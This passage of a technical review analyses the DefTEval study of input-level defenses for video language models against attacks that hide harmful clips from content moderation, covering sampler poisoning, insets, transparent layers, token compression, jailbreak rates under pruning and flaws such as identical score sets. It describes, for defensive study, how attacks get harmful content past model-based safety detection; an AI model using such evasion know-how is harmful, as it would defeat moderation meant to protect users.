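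There is less evidence that VALD works against attackers who know about it. Kadvil and Tal present results for two attacks from 2023 that use the vision encoder but predate the defense. An informed attacker could try to make the cropped copies agree with the attacked picture, which would then pass the first check.

### The missing tests on video

All the defense results in this section come from still images. No published study seems to have tested random noise, SmoothShift, VALD, CoDefend or the full-resolution purifiers on a video language model under a bounded perturbation. This is the main gap in the evidence on whether image defenses work on video.

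The few direct tests on video examined different attacks or defenses. The PoisonVID paper tested seven defenses against a perturbation that changes which frames the sampler picks, so its results don't show how well a defense repairs the frames that reach the model. *Protecting Your Video Content* did use perturbations that change a video language model's answers, but it tested only simple steps such as resizing and averaging, and the attack was designed with these in mind.

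Huang and colleagues studied attacks rather than defenses, but one of their results may be relevant to SmoothShift. Their perturbation worked best when neighboring frames shared exactly the same pattern. When they warped the pattern to follow the motion in the video, average attack success fell from 58% to 43%. They meant the warping to help the attack, but suggest that it distorted the perturbation instead. If so, SmoothShift's small shifts and rotations might weaken such attacks too.

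JPEG compression at quality 20 more than doubled Qwen3-VL's accuracy on attacked photographs, but it barely helped the video classifiers that Jiang and colleagues tested. A defense that works on photographs therefore may not work on video.

Researchers could close much of this gap by running the image defenses on the attacked videos from Huang and colleagues, which already cover four models and five limits. They would need to report accuracy on both clean and attacked videos, because attack success alone could be misleading. Cleaning a video alters it slightly. If that changes about 15% of correct answers, as other small alterations do, even a defense that removed the whole perturbation would appear to let about 15% of attacks through.

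## Eleven defenses tested against attacks that hide content from video language models

DefTEval, by Zhu and colleagues, is the broadest test of input-level defenses on video language models. It uses attacks that hide visible content. On average, a defense recovered about four of every hundred videos that a model had missed, which is a strong reason not to rely on these defenses for content moderation. But the study lacks several controls, so it is less clear why the defenses fail and whether their few successes are real.

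### How the study works

Zhu and colleagues tested all 825 combinations, or cells, of five models, eleven defenses, five attacks and three kinds of harmful content (crime, pornography and violence). They scored each cell on 100 attacked videos. Testing every combination lets them compare the effect of changing the defense with the effect of changing the model, the attack or the content.

The models are LLaVA-Video-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B-DPO, LLaVA-Video-32B, ShareGPT4Video-8B and VideoLLaMA3. All five are open models from 2024 or early 2025, and each received 32 frames per video.

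Three of the attacks work by omission. Two are versions of PoisonVID, one aimed at the prompt-guided sampler AKS and the other at FRAG, also a prompt-guided sampler. The third replaces a short stretch of the video, which uniform sampling mostly skips. The remaining two attacks, a small inset picture and a transparent layer, work by suppression.

The sampler usually didn't skip the harmful clip entirely. Zhu and colleagues note that roughly one of the 32 sampled frames still came from it. No defense can recover a scene the sampler has skipped, but that doesn't explain a failure when one harmful frame did reach the defense.

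The study included only defenses that work without changing the model and have public code. The first condition excluded methods such as FARE and Sim-CLIP, which retrain the vision encoder to resist attacks. Ten of the eleven defenses were designed for images, and most of them appear in the earlier sections. The exception is ICC, a form of compression that preserves the important regions of a picture better than the rest.

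For each video, the model answered a fixed question about one category of content. Zhu and colleagues turned off random sampling of the model's words, so the same input should produce the same answer. They counted a clear "yes" as a detection, unless the model explicitly described something other than the harmful clip. They also counted refusals as detections, assuming the harmful content had triggered the model's safety training.

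The harmful detection rate (HDR) is again the share of previously missed videos that the model flags with the defense in place. It is zero without a defense because the researchers selected only videos the model had missed.

### Results by attack and defense

The mean HDR was 4.9% for omission attacks and 3.0% for suppression attacks. The ten image defenses averaged 4.2% and VideoPure 3.4%. The next table gives each defense's average, calculated from the 825 published scores.

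| Defense | All attacks | Omission | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComDefend | 6.2% | 8.1% | 3.4% |
| PAD | 5.8% | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| ICC | 4.8% | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Total variation minimization | 4.6% | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| DiffPure | 4.5% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 3.7% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Pixel deflection | 3.7% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Image quilting | 3.6% | 4.6% | 2.2% |
| VideoPure | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
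| Random resizing and padding | 3.2% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| Super-resolution | 1.9% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

Even the best defense left about 94 of every 100 missed videos undetected, so the ranking has little practical value. PAD comes first under suppression, even though one might expect a patch finder to remove the inset picture and the evidence with it. VideoPure comes second under suppression, ahead of nine image defenses, despite a low overall average that comes entirely from omission.

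Averages by attack complicate the comparison between omission and suppression.

| Attack | Type | Mean HDR |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonVID against FRAG | omission | 7.6% |
| PoisonVID against AKS | omission | 3.9% |
| Inset picture | suppression | 3.8% |
| Replaced segment | omission | 3.2% |
| Transparent layer | suppression | 2.2% |

Most of the gap between the two types comes from one attack. Without PoisonVID against FRAG, the omission average drops from 4.9% to 3.5%, close to the 3.0% for suppression. The FRAG version of PoisonVID has the highest average of the five, which contradicts Zhu and colleagues' statement that defenses are least effective under PoisonVID. The average may be higher because this attack more often leaves a few harmful frames in the sample, so a small change in the pixels is enough to change the answer.

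The defenses do no better when all 32 frames contain the harmful clip, so the suppression results still support one of the study's main conclusions, that something later in the model must also be losing the content. A test in which Zhu and colleagues removed token compression also supports this conclusion.

A few scores were much higher than the averages. PAD had the highest score in the study, 42%, with LLaVA-Video-32B on pornographic inset pictures. It reached 41% with the same model and category under PoisonVID against FRAG. A defense recovered at least a quarter of the missed videos in only about 25 of the 825 cells, and nearly all of those involved pornography.

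### What explains the differences

Zhu and colleagues used an analysis of variance to measure how much each factor contributes to the differences in HDR between cells. They first summed the squared differences between each cell's HDR and the overall mean of 4.1%. They then calculated how much of this total sum of squares comes from differences between the average HDRs for each level of a factor.

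For the defenses, each average covers 75 cells, so

SS(defense) = 75 · Σ (mean HDR of defense − overall mean)²

This comes to about 1,100. Dividing by the total of about 35,500 gives η², the share of the variance that the factor explains.

| Source of variance | Sum of squares | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 9,013 | 25.4% |
| Content category | 3,356 | 9.4% |
| Attack | 2,812 | 7.9% |
| Defense | 1,097 | 3.1% |
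| Residual | 19,263 | 54.2% |

The choice of model explains about eight times as much as the choice of defense. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the defense is the least consequential choice in the evaluation. That is correct for these eleven defenses, but it doesn't mean that defenses matter little in general, because the share depends on which ones the researchers included. Adding a twelfth defense that scored 50% in every cell would have raised the share for defenses from 3.1% to about 81% without changing any existing result. The share is small mainly because the eleven defenses have similar averages, all of which are low.

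The largest share, 54.2%, is the residual, meaning everything the four separate averages can't explain. It consists of interactions and sampling noise. Interactions are effects of particular combinations, such as a defense that helps only with one model and one kind of content. Sampling noise arises because each score comes from only 100 videos.

Zhu and colleagues don't separate these parts, but their published scores allow a rough estimate. If the 100 videos in a cell are independent, the variance due to chance is about HDR · (100 − HDR)/100, in squared percentage points. For an HDR of 4%, that is 4 × 96/100 = 3.8, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. The variances for all 825 cells add up to roughly 2,900, or 8% of the total sum of squares. That leaves about 46% for interactions, slightly more than all four main effects combined.

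Particular combinations therefore matter much more than the main effects suggest. The inset-picture attack on LLaVA-Video-32B is a good example.

| Defense | Pornography | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| PAD | 42% | 5% |
| DiffPure | 27% | 2% |
| VideoPure | 26% | 0% |
| ComDefend | 18% | 5% |
| Total variation minimization | 14% | 7% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 14% | 6% |
| ICC | 8% | 5% |
| Image quilting | 8% | 1% |
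| Pixel deflection | 6% | 4% |
| Random resizing and padding | 6% | 2% |
| Super-resolution | 5% | 1% |

With the same model and attack, the choice of defense changes the score by 37 points for pornography and 7 points for violence, though much of the 7-point change could be chance. An average over all cells hides this difference. Someone using this model would have a reason to investigate PAD further, but couldn't expect the benefit to carry over to another model or category.

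### How precise the scores are

Individual scores are less precise than they look. Many studies calculate a margin of error from the normal distribution, which works poorly for small tests with scores near zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) found that such intervals are often too narrow. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which still works when a model gets every question wrong.

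| Videos detected out of 100 | Normal 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–0% | 0–3.7% |
| 5 | 0.7–9.3% | 2.2–11.2% |
| 15 | 8.0–22.0% | 9.3–23.3% |
| 42 | 32.3–51.7% | 32.8–51.8% |

A score of zero could therefore occur with a true rate of up to almost 4%, close to the study's overall average. PAD's 42% is clearly too far above 4% to be due to chance, even for the highest of 825 scores.

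The true uncertainty may be larger, because the videos in a cell may not be independent. Zhu and colleagues followed the procedure of Cao and colleagues, who selected only ten harmful clips per category and paired each of 200 ordinary videos with one of them at random. If DefTEval also used ten clips, each one appears in about ten of the 100 videos in a cell, so a clip that is easy to recognize would raise the score through several videos.

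With ten videos per clip, the sampling variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results for videos that share a clip. If ρ = 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so 100 videos provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. Sampling noise would then account for about 23% of the total variance instead of 8%. Interactions would still account for about 31%, more than any single factor.

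### Would a meaningless change do as well?

Zhu and colleagues argue that any HDR above zero must be due to the defense, because the undefended score is zero. The defense did change the input, but the model may have changed its answer for reasons unrelated to removing a perturbation or revealing the harmful content.

Vision-language models change some of their answers after harmless alterations to an image. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted, padded, cropped, rescaled and rotated still images, and added distracting text to some. On one set of questions, these changes altered 4% to 9% of the answers on average, depending on the model, with random sampling turned off. Shifts of at most 16 pixels alone altered 4% to 8%. The mean HDR of 4.1% is at the lower end of this range, so shifting the picture slightly might achieve the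 same result.

Newer models have the same problem. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B and found that at least one natural change altered the model's answer for more than a third of the images. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that subtle changes in exposure altered 9.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 21.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's. Those questions required several steps of reasoning, which gives an early difference more chances to affect the final answer than a yes-or-no question does.

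A model may not give the same answer twice, even when the input is unchanged. *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than DefTEval, repeated a video test with random word sampling turned off. Small differences in the graphics card's calculations changed 2.3% of Qwen3-VL's answers and 3.7% of Qwen2.5-VL's, but none of InternVL2.5's. The undefended score in DefTEval is zero on the run that selected the videos, but it might be slightly above zero if the researchers ran the same videos again.

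This is more likely to matter because the test includes only videos the model missed. For some of them, the model was almost as likely to answer "yes" as "no", so any small change will turn some of these answers into "yes". The HDR can't show changes from "yes" to "no", because every video in the test started with a "no".

These studies don't show how large the effect is in DefTEval, because they used different questions and mostly different models, and they counted changes in every direction. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B-DPO scored close to zero under all eleven defenses, so a meaningless change presumably wouldn't affect its answers either. On a model whose answers change more easily, the same control might score 5% or more, but it is much less likely to reach 42%.

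A fair control would shift every frame by a pixel or two and calculate the HDR as before, separately for each model, attack and category. Only the improvement over that score would count in the defense's favor. A second control could sample slightly different frames without altering their pixels. In *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers*, shifting a uniform grid of eight frames by a fraction of its spacing changed about a fifth of the answers to multiple-choice questions, while accuracy barely changed. With 32 frames, the number used in DefTEval, the shift still changed 12% of answers on one benchmark and 22% on another. If sampling different frames recovered as many hidden videos as a diffusion purifier, a platform could do without the purifier.

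### False alarms and lost detections

A defense can raise its HDR simply by making the model answer "yes" more often, and DefTEval includes no harmless videos that would reveal this.

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 uploaded videos contain hidden harmful clips that the model misses, a defense with an HDR of 4% catches four of them. If it also raised the false-alarm rate by one percentage point, it would flag about 1,000 more harmless videos.

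PAD's best results particularly need this check because its black masks can look like censorship when they cover part of a person. A model might answer "yes" to a question about pornography because of the mask, even if PAD completely covered the inset picture. No published result tests this explanation, but running PAD on the original videos would quickly show whether it produces false alarms.

The necessary videos already exist, since each attacked video starts as a harmless one. Cao and colleagues included 100 harmless examples per category in a separate test of LLaVA-Video-7B, and the model correctly recognized most of them. That test used no defense, so it doesn't show how well the model recognizes harmless videos after a defense alters their frames.

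Other recent studies of video safety report both kinds of error. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on videos whose parts are harmless separately but harmful together. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized 17.9% of the harmful videos and 97.1% of the harmless ones. When the prompt included a list of harm categories, these figures rose to 44.3% and 99.0%. Because both improved, the gain can't be due simply to the model labeling more videos harmful.

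*Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) tested safety filters for generated video in a similar way. One filter blocked 366 of 374 unsafe requests and none of 225 harmless ones. Like DefTEval, *HarmVideoBench* (2026) does not test for false alarms, but it lists this among its limitations and proposes adding difficult harmless videos, such as documentaries about hate speech.

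HDR also excludes videos that the model flagged without a defense. For pornographic inset pictures, Cao and colleagues found an average miss rate of 76% without a defense. Of 1,000 such videos, a model with that miss rate would flag 240 and miss 760. A defense with an HDR of 4% would recover about 30 of the 760. If it also made the model miss 13% of the other 240, it would lose about 31, and the model would flag slightly fewer videos than before. Blurring or redrawing a small inset could easily make some of these videos harder to recognize. Measuring the effect would require running each defense on all attacked videos, including those on which the attack failed.

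### What counts as a detection

Counting refusals as detections is reasonable if, for example, a platform sends every refused video to a human moderator. But a refusal doesn't show that the model recognized the harmful clip. The model might refuse because the question mentions pornography, or because a defense has made the frames look strange. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many detections were refusals, so readers can't check whether refusals contribute to the high scores for pornography.

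*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) handled refusals differently, treating blocked or unreadable responses as impossible to evaluate and reporting their number separately. Gemini's provider blocked only two to six of 300 videos, depending on the form of the input, but the older open models in DefTEval may refuse at a different rate, especially on altered frames.

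An ordinary "yes" can be misleading too. Cao and colleagues asked LLaVA-style follow-up questions about attacked videos that a model had flagged, including when and where the harmful scene appeared and what it showed. In the examples they present, the model never gave the right time, and it sometimes described a harmless part of the original video or something that wasn't there. Zhu and colleagues reject a "yes" if the model explicitly names the wrong subject, which removes some of these cases, but they can't reject a wrong "yes" when the model gives no description. Asking for a description every time would show how many of the recovered videos the model had understood.

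### No test of the attacks the defenses were built for

Zhu and colleagues didn't test the defenses against bounded perturbations that change a video language model's answers. That test would have been a positive control, showing whether each defense worked properly on these models with these settings. Without it, a low HDR could mean either that the defense works as designed but isn't suited to hidden content, or that it doesn't work on this kind of model at all.

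PoisonVID doesn't fill this gap, because its bounded perturbation has already misled the sampler by the time the defenses run.

The first explanation is still more likely for most of the image defenses. Total variation minimization, for example, doubled the accuracy of a still-image model under one gray-box attack, but nothing in its design would help it reveal a plainly visible inset. For VideoPure, the second explanation is just as plausible, because the widely spaced frames in DefTEval differ so much from the continuous clips VideoPure was made for.

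A better experiment would attack each video in two ways, with a bounded perturbation and with hidden content, and run the same defenses with the same settings on both versions. If a defense restored the right answers after the perturbation but not after the hidden content, the type of attack would be the cause.

### Two identical sets of results

The scores for DiffPure and PAD on LLaVA-Video-7B are the same in all 15 cells.

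| Attack | Crime | Pornography | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonVID against AKS | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| PoisonVID against FRAG | 6% | 5% | 15% |
| Replaced segment | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Inset picture | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Transparent layer | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The two defenses work in completely different ways. On LLaVA-Video-32B, they score 27% and 42% against pornographic inset pictures, and 3% and 23% against pornography in a transparent layer.

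The 15 matching scores are very unlikely to be a coincidence. If the results were independent, the chance of all 15 matching would be less than one in a billion, even if both defenses had the same true detection rate in every cell. The results aren't fully independent if both defenses ran on the same videos, since some videos may be easy to recover with any change. But the defenses would still have to recover almost exactly the same number of videos every time, which they don't do on most of the other models.

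The identical PoisonVID scores for the two defenses most likely come from a data-handling mistake, such as copying one set of scores into the wrong rows or evaluating the same saved answers twice. The researchers could also have given the model the same frames under both labels. A failure to apply either defense is less likely, because the unaltered videos should have scored near zero, not 15%. Zhu and colleagues describe the scores as similar in size and don't mention that they are identical.

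If one set is wrong, the error affects only 15 of 825 cells, so it can't change the overall result much. It matters more for claims about PAD or DiffPure on this model. Zhu and colleagues also chose these two defenses for their test of token compression because they considered them the strongest against suppression. In the averages above, PAD ranks first, but VideoPure is slightly ahead of DiffPure.

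The text contains other small inconsistencies. It mentions 120 combinations of defense, attack and category per model, but eleven defenses, five attacks and three categories make 165. Eight defenses would make 120, so that figure may come from an earlier version of the study. The text also says ShareGPT4Video scores 0% to 2% under PoisonVID and the inset attack, apart from isolated results with PAD and DiffPure, but the published scores include 17% with ICC. These inconsistencies don't reverse the main finding, but the researchers should check the scores against the original model outputs before anyone uses them to choose a defense.

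### The limits the researchers state

Zhu and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models, samplers and attacks they tested, so they don't regard the low scores as proof that no future input-level defense could work. They used only a yes-or-no detection task and expect that longer summaries or conversations about a video could fail in additional ways. They also acknowledge that defenses at other stages of processing might do better.

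## What the model does with the defended frames

After a defense returns the frames, the model then compresses them. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this step erases hidden content that their eleven defenses leave in the picture. When the researchers turned compression off, the models flagged more than twice as many of the videos they had previously missed. But the models still missed about 89 of every 100 videos, so compression explains at most some of the misses.

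### What pooling leaves of a small region

LLaVA-NeXT-Video, one of the models in the study, divides each frame into a grid of 24 by 24 patches and turns each patch into a token. That makes 576 tokens per frame, or 18,432 for 32 frames. According to its developers, LLaVA (2024), the 7B model was built for 4,096 tokens, and a change to how it encodes positions stretches this to 8,192. The model therefore averages each block of 2 by 2 neighboring tokens:

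p = (t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄) / 4

The table shows the effect on a frame with an inset picture that spans a sixth of its height and width.

| | Before pooling | After 2×2 pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for 32 frames | 18,432 | 4,608 |
| Tokens for one frame | 576 | 144 |
| Tokens for the inset | 16 | 4 |
| Inset's share of the frame's tokens | 2.8% | 2.8% |

After pooling, the inset keeps its share of the tokens but loses detail. If a feature has the value 8 in the token for a patch showing a weapon and 0 in the other three tokens in its block, the pooled token has the value 2. Blocks that straddle the inset's edge lose even more because they mix in background. If the inset sits one patch off the pooling grid in both directions, it touches nine pooled tokens. One describes the inset alone, four are half background, and four are three-quarters background.

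Cao and colleagues compare pooling to a low-pass filter, which weakens sharp local changes and keeps broad ones. The comparison suggests pooling should harm a transparent layer less, because the layer covers the whole frame. The comparison is rough, since each token from a real encoder also carries some information about the rest of the frame.

### Tiling, merging and pruning

Some models save tokens by tiling several frames into one picture and treating it as a photograph. *An Image Grid Can Be Worth a Video* (2024) found that still-image models answered video questions better with a grid of six frames than with a single random frame. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, ShareGPT4Video-8B, the model from *ShareGPT4Video* (2024), tiles all 32 frames into one picture and then cuts it into a 2 by 2 grid of sub-images. If each sub-image yields 576 tokens, as in LLaVA-NeXT, each frame gets about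 72 tokens, and the inset from the example gets two.

*A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) also describes methods that choose tokens by their content. Similarity-based methods merge or drop tokens that resemble each other. Attention-based methods keep the tokens that receive the most attention inside the model. An inset that looks nothing like its surroundings could survive merging better than it survives pooling, but an attention-based method could remove it completely if it receives little attention.

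VideoLLaMA3 shrinks each frame's token grid by a factor of two in both directions, then drops patches whose pixels barely differ from the previous frame (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *VideoLLaMA 3*). A defense could in principle change how many patches are dropped. Fresh random noise in each frame would make unchanged patches look different, so the model would keep more of them, while smoothing could make it keep fewer. In practice, the step has little effect. *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* (2026) measured it in 45 configurations and found that it removed at most about 4% of tokens on average.

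Standard benchmarks barely reveal what compression loses. In *Rethinking Visual Token Compression for Video Large Language Models* (2026), pooling to a quarter of the tokens lowered LLaVA-OneVision-7B's average score on five benchmarks only from 59.3 to 58.2. *VidToC* (2026) reports 60.2% on the Video-MME benchmark without compression, 58.2% with pooling and 58.1% with a method that merges similar tokens. A version that dropped tokens instead of merging them scored 55.2%. A developer relying on such scores could reasonably choose pooling without noticing that the model had become worse at recognizing small insets.

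### Switching compression off

Zhu and colleagues tested how compression affects detection when DiffPure and PAD are used against inset pictures and transparent layers. They turned off pooling in the three LLaVA models and both compression steps in VideoLLaMA3. For ShareGPT4Video, they enlarged the grid of sub-images from 2 by 2 to 4 by 4. HDR is the share of previously missed videos that a model flags. With these changes, the average HDR rose from 4.8% to 11.0%.

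The next table combines the changes they report with their original scores. Each figure is an average over both defenses and both attacks.

| Model | Crime | Pornography | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-32B | 6.5% → 23.5% | 23.8% → 38.5% | 4.0% → 10.3% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 4.8% → 9.5% | 21.5% → 49.5% | 4.3% → 0.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B-DPO | 0.3% → 6.8% | 0.3% → 7.0% | 0.0% → 0.3% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 0.5% → 0.5% | 2.0% → 6.0% | 0.5% → 3.0% |
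| ShareGPT4Video-8B | 0.8% → 1.0% | 0.8% → 3.0% | 1.8% → 6.0% |

LLaVA-Video-32B and VideoLLaMA3 account for 72% of the total gain. The gains of 17.0 points on crime and 28.0 on pornography are too large to be chance, so compression affects these two models' outputs. VideoLLaMA3's improvement probably comes from restoring the full token grid, since its other compression step removes little.

Zhu and colleagues say that LLaVA-Video-7B and ShareGPT4Video gain little because their internal representations contain no usable trace of the harmful content. That doesn't fit the results for LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B-DPO, which had the lowest scores with compression but gained almost 7 points in two categories without it. A simpler explanation for ShareGPT4Video's small gain is that it still had only about 288 tokens per frame after the change, half as many as LLaVA-NeXT-Video without pooling. LLaVA-Video-7B's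 gain is uncertain because its original scores include the suspiciously identical results for DiffPure and PAD.

Zhu and colleagues also didn't test the undefended models without compression, so readers can't tell whether the DiffPure and PAD defenses contributed to the 11.0%. The undefended models might have done just as well or better.

The longer input may itself have changed some answers. Without pooling, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B-DPO received 18,432 visual tokens, more than twice its extended limit of 8,192. The LLaVA developers warn that going over the limit can produce nonsensical output. Some of the new detections could therefore be unreliable "yes" answers. However, VideoLLaMA3's drop to almost zero on violence suggests it wasn't answering "yes" more often to every question.

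Zhu and colleagues average their scores across the two attacks, so their results also don't show whether removing compression helps against transparent layers. If pooling mainly destroys local detail, most of the gain should be against inset pictures. Scoring each attack separately would be a simple way to check this explanation.

Turning off compression, in this case 2×2 pooling, would also reduce the number of frames a model could process with the same number of tokens from 32 to 8. The chance of sampling a randomly timed 5-second event in a 10-minute video would then fall from 27% to 7%, so a model that became better at recognizing small insets would become worse at catching short scenes. Models that accept longer inputs have room for more frames and more detail in each. Gemini's two resolution settings would allow a similar experiment on a current model within its normal limits.

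### Compression and robustness in still-image models

Research on still images supports the idea that compression affects robustness, but compression can raise or lower it. In *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added random noise of up to 16/255 or 32/255 to photographs. The noise lowered accuracy more when the model kept only its highest-ranked tokens, and the drop grew as it kept fewer. When they made the model use the ranking from the clean photograph, accuracy returned almost to normal, so the noise had done most of its damage by changing which tokens the model kept.

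Defenses that add random noise could therefore make such a model discard the wrong tokens. The LLaVA models that Zhu and colleagues tested use fixed pooling, which doesn't rank tokens, so the finding doesn't apply directly to them.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still There, No Longer Seen*, studied attacked images that a model answered questions about correctly with all its tokens but wrongly after compression. They swapped 7.5% of the kept tokens for discarded ones, without changing the total number. Swaps chosen with knowledge of the correct answer fixed 42.0% of the errors, which shows that the choice of tokens matters as well as the number. But random swaps also fixed 17.4%, so an arbitrary change inside the model can correct many errors in a test set that contains only errors. Zhu and colleagues used such a set in their compression test, without a random control.

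The results for jailbreaks are more complicated. *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight compression methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a still-image model.

| Compression | Jailbreak success |
|---|---|
| None | 54.0% |
| Random removal of 75% of tokens | 52.7% |
| Selective removal of 75% (six methods) | 59.8–63.2% |
| Learned summaries replacing over 99% (two methods) | 32.0% and 46.8% |

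Wang and colleagues explain the increase by the share of attention that goes to harmful parts of the image:

ρ = S / (S + N)

S is the total attention weight of the harmful tokens and N that of the harmless ones, before normalization. If S = 2 and N = 8, ρ is 20%. Selective methods mostly discard background, so N might fall to 2 while S stays the same, which raises ρ to 50%. Random removal shrinks both S and N and leaves ρ at about 20%. The two methods with learned summaries spread attention more evenly, but they also come with their own trained models, so compression may not be the only reason for their lower scores.

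The same effect could be useful for content moderation, where the model should pay attention to a violent inset. Discarding the background could help it do that, provided that the inset's tokens survive. No published study seems to have tested this.

Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* that removing the visual tokens least related to the text raised Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate for harmful requests from 20.4% to 33.7%. Plain average pooling raised the rate from 15.5% to 21.3% on LLaVA-OneVision but slightly lowered it on Qwen2.5-VL.

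### The role of the language model

Zhu and colleagues also blame fusion, the stage at which the language model combines the visual tokens with the question, but they didn't test this explanation separately. The videos that remain undetected without compression don't prove that fusion is at fault, because the encoder may have missed the content, the defense may have damaged it, or the language model may have received it and still answered "no".

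The best evidence for a fusion problem is indirect. Cao and colleagues compared LLaVA-Video-7B with its own vision encoder on 100 harmless and 100 harmful videos per category, using a probe to classify the videos directly from the encoder's output. Both did well on harmless videos, but the full model recognized far fewer harmful ones than the probe did. The encoder's output therefore contained useful information that didn't reach the answer. However, the full model also includes pooling and the projector, so the comparison doesn't isolate the language model.

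Another experiment by Cao and colleagues suggests that pooling isn't the only problem. LLaVA-Video-7B didn't reliably detect insets in all three categories until they covered a quarter of the frame. For crime, the miss rate still fluctuated as the inset grew to fill the entire frame, even though content that large has plenty of tokens after pooling.

A direct test would be to run the same probe on the tokens after compression. If the probe detected the harmful content and the model still answered "no", the loss would have to occur after compression. Researchers could also increase the weight of the visual tokens inside the language model and measure both detections and false alarms.

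### Whether the defenses restore hidden content

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether a defense makes harmful content easier for a vision encoder to recognize. Before and after applying each defense, they ran the sampled frames through SigLIP, an encoder trained to give matching images and texts similar vectors, and measured the cosine similarity between the frames and descriptions of the harmful category.

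Under omission, the harmful clip appears in about one sampled frame, so they measured how far the highest similarity in the video exceeds the median. Under suppression, the clip appears in every frame, so they instead took the change in similarity to the correct category and subtracted the change for the two other categories, which removes shifts that affect all descriptions equally. For a violent clip, if similarity to violence fell by 0.03 and similarity to the others fell by 0.01, the result would be −0.02.

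| Defense | Change under omission | Change under suppression | HDR under suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD | −5.8% | −4.2% | 5.9% |
| VideoPure | −21.1% | −29.3% | 3.7% |
| DiffPure | −5.7% | −18.0% | 3.6% |
| ComDefend | +1.3% | −8.1% | 3.4% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | −0.7% | +0.1% | 3.0% |
| ICC | −1.8% | −2.2% | 2.7% |
| Total variation minimization | −2.6% | −17.7% | 2.7% |
| Random resizing and padding | −1.0% | −7.5% | 2.6% |
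| Image quilting | −2.6% | −25.1% | 2.2% |
| Pixel deflection | −2.9% | −1.8% | 2.1% |
| Super-resolution | −0.1% | −0.2% | 1.2% |

Only two of the 22 changes are positive, and both are tiny. The largest losses under suppression come from methods that redraw or smooth the frame, as expected, since these methods cannot separate a faint layer or a small inset from unwanted detail. DiffPure may therefore have lowered the results of the compression test by weakening the content before the model received it.

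The similarity scores don't predict detections, however. VideoPure weakens the harmful content most under suppression but has the second-highest HDR. The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.4, which could easily be chance with eleven defenses. If defenses worked by revealing hidden content, the correlation should be positive. The results are more consistent with altered frames changing some uncertain answers to "yes".

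A defense recovers only about four videos in a hundred, so the average change in similarity could hide an improvement if the defense makes the content clearer in those four but blurs it in the rest. Comparing the change for recovered and unrecovered videos would show whether this happens. For some of the models, SigLIP is also only a stand-in for the actual encoder, which may respond differently.

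### Why two models detect more than the others

The average HDR over all defenses, attacks and categories varies widely between models.

| Model | Mean HDR |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-32B | 8.2% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 7.9% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 2.4% |
| ShareGPT4Video-8B | 2.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B-DPO | 0.1% |

Size alone can't explain the ranking, because VideoLLaMA3 has at most 7 billion parameters and nearly matches a model with 32 billion. Encoder type alone can't explain it either, because VideoLLaMA3 and LLaVA-Video-7B both use versions of SigLIP, though VideoLLaMA3's developers retrained theirs to handle images of any resolution. Token budgets don't match the order, since LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B-DPO has about twice as many tokens per frame as ShareGPT4Video but a lower HDR. The language model may matter, since the three models built on Qwen have the highest averages, but these models also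 differ in their training data.

Even the two LLaVA-Video models may differ in more than size. *LLaVA-Video* (2024) presents models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. The model that Zhu and colleagues call LLaVA-Video-32B is probably LLaVA-NeXT-Video, a 32B model from an earlier generation that Cao and colleagues tested.

Zhu and colleagues suggest safety training as another factor. The "DPO" in LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B-DPO stands for direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer better answers. Its developers used AI feedback to improve its answers about videos, not to teach it to recognize harmful content. Such training could make a model less likely to report something it barely recognizes, but that is speculation. Differences in refusal rates could also affect the ranking, because refusals count as detections.

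A low HDR also doesn't mean that a model is poor at detecting harmful content. In the earlier tests by Cao and colleagues, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B-DPO caught 59% of pornographic insets without a defense, the best result of the five models. The 32B model caught 35%. HDR leaves out these successes. Adding them back gives

total detection = D + (1 − D) · HDR

where D is the detection rate without a defense. The 32B model's average HDR on these insets is 15.8%, so its total is 35% + 65% × 15.8%, or about 45%. With PAD, its best defense, the total is 62%. The undefended DPO model, at 59%, therefore beats the 32B model with an average defense and nearly matches it with PAD. This is a rough estimate, because it combines two studies and assumes that a defense never causes a model to miss something it would have caught. But it shows why a platform shouldn't choose a model by HDR alone.

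### Content that one frame can show

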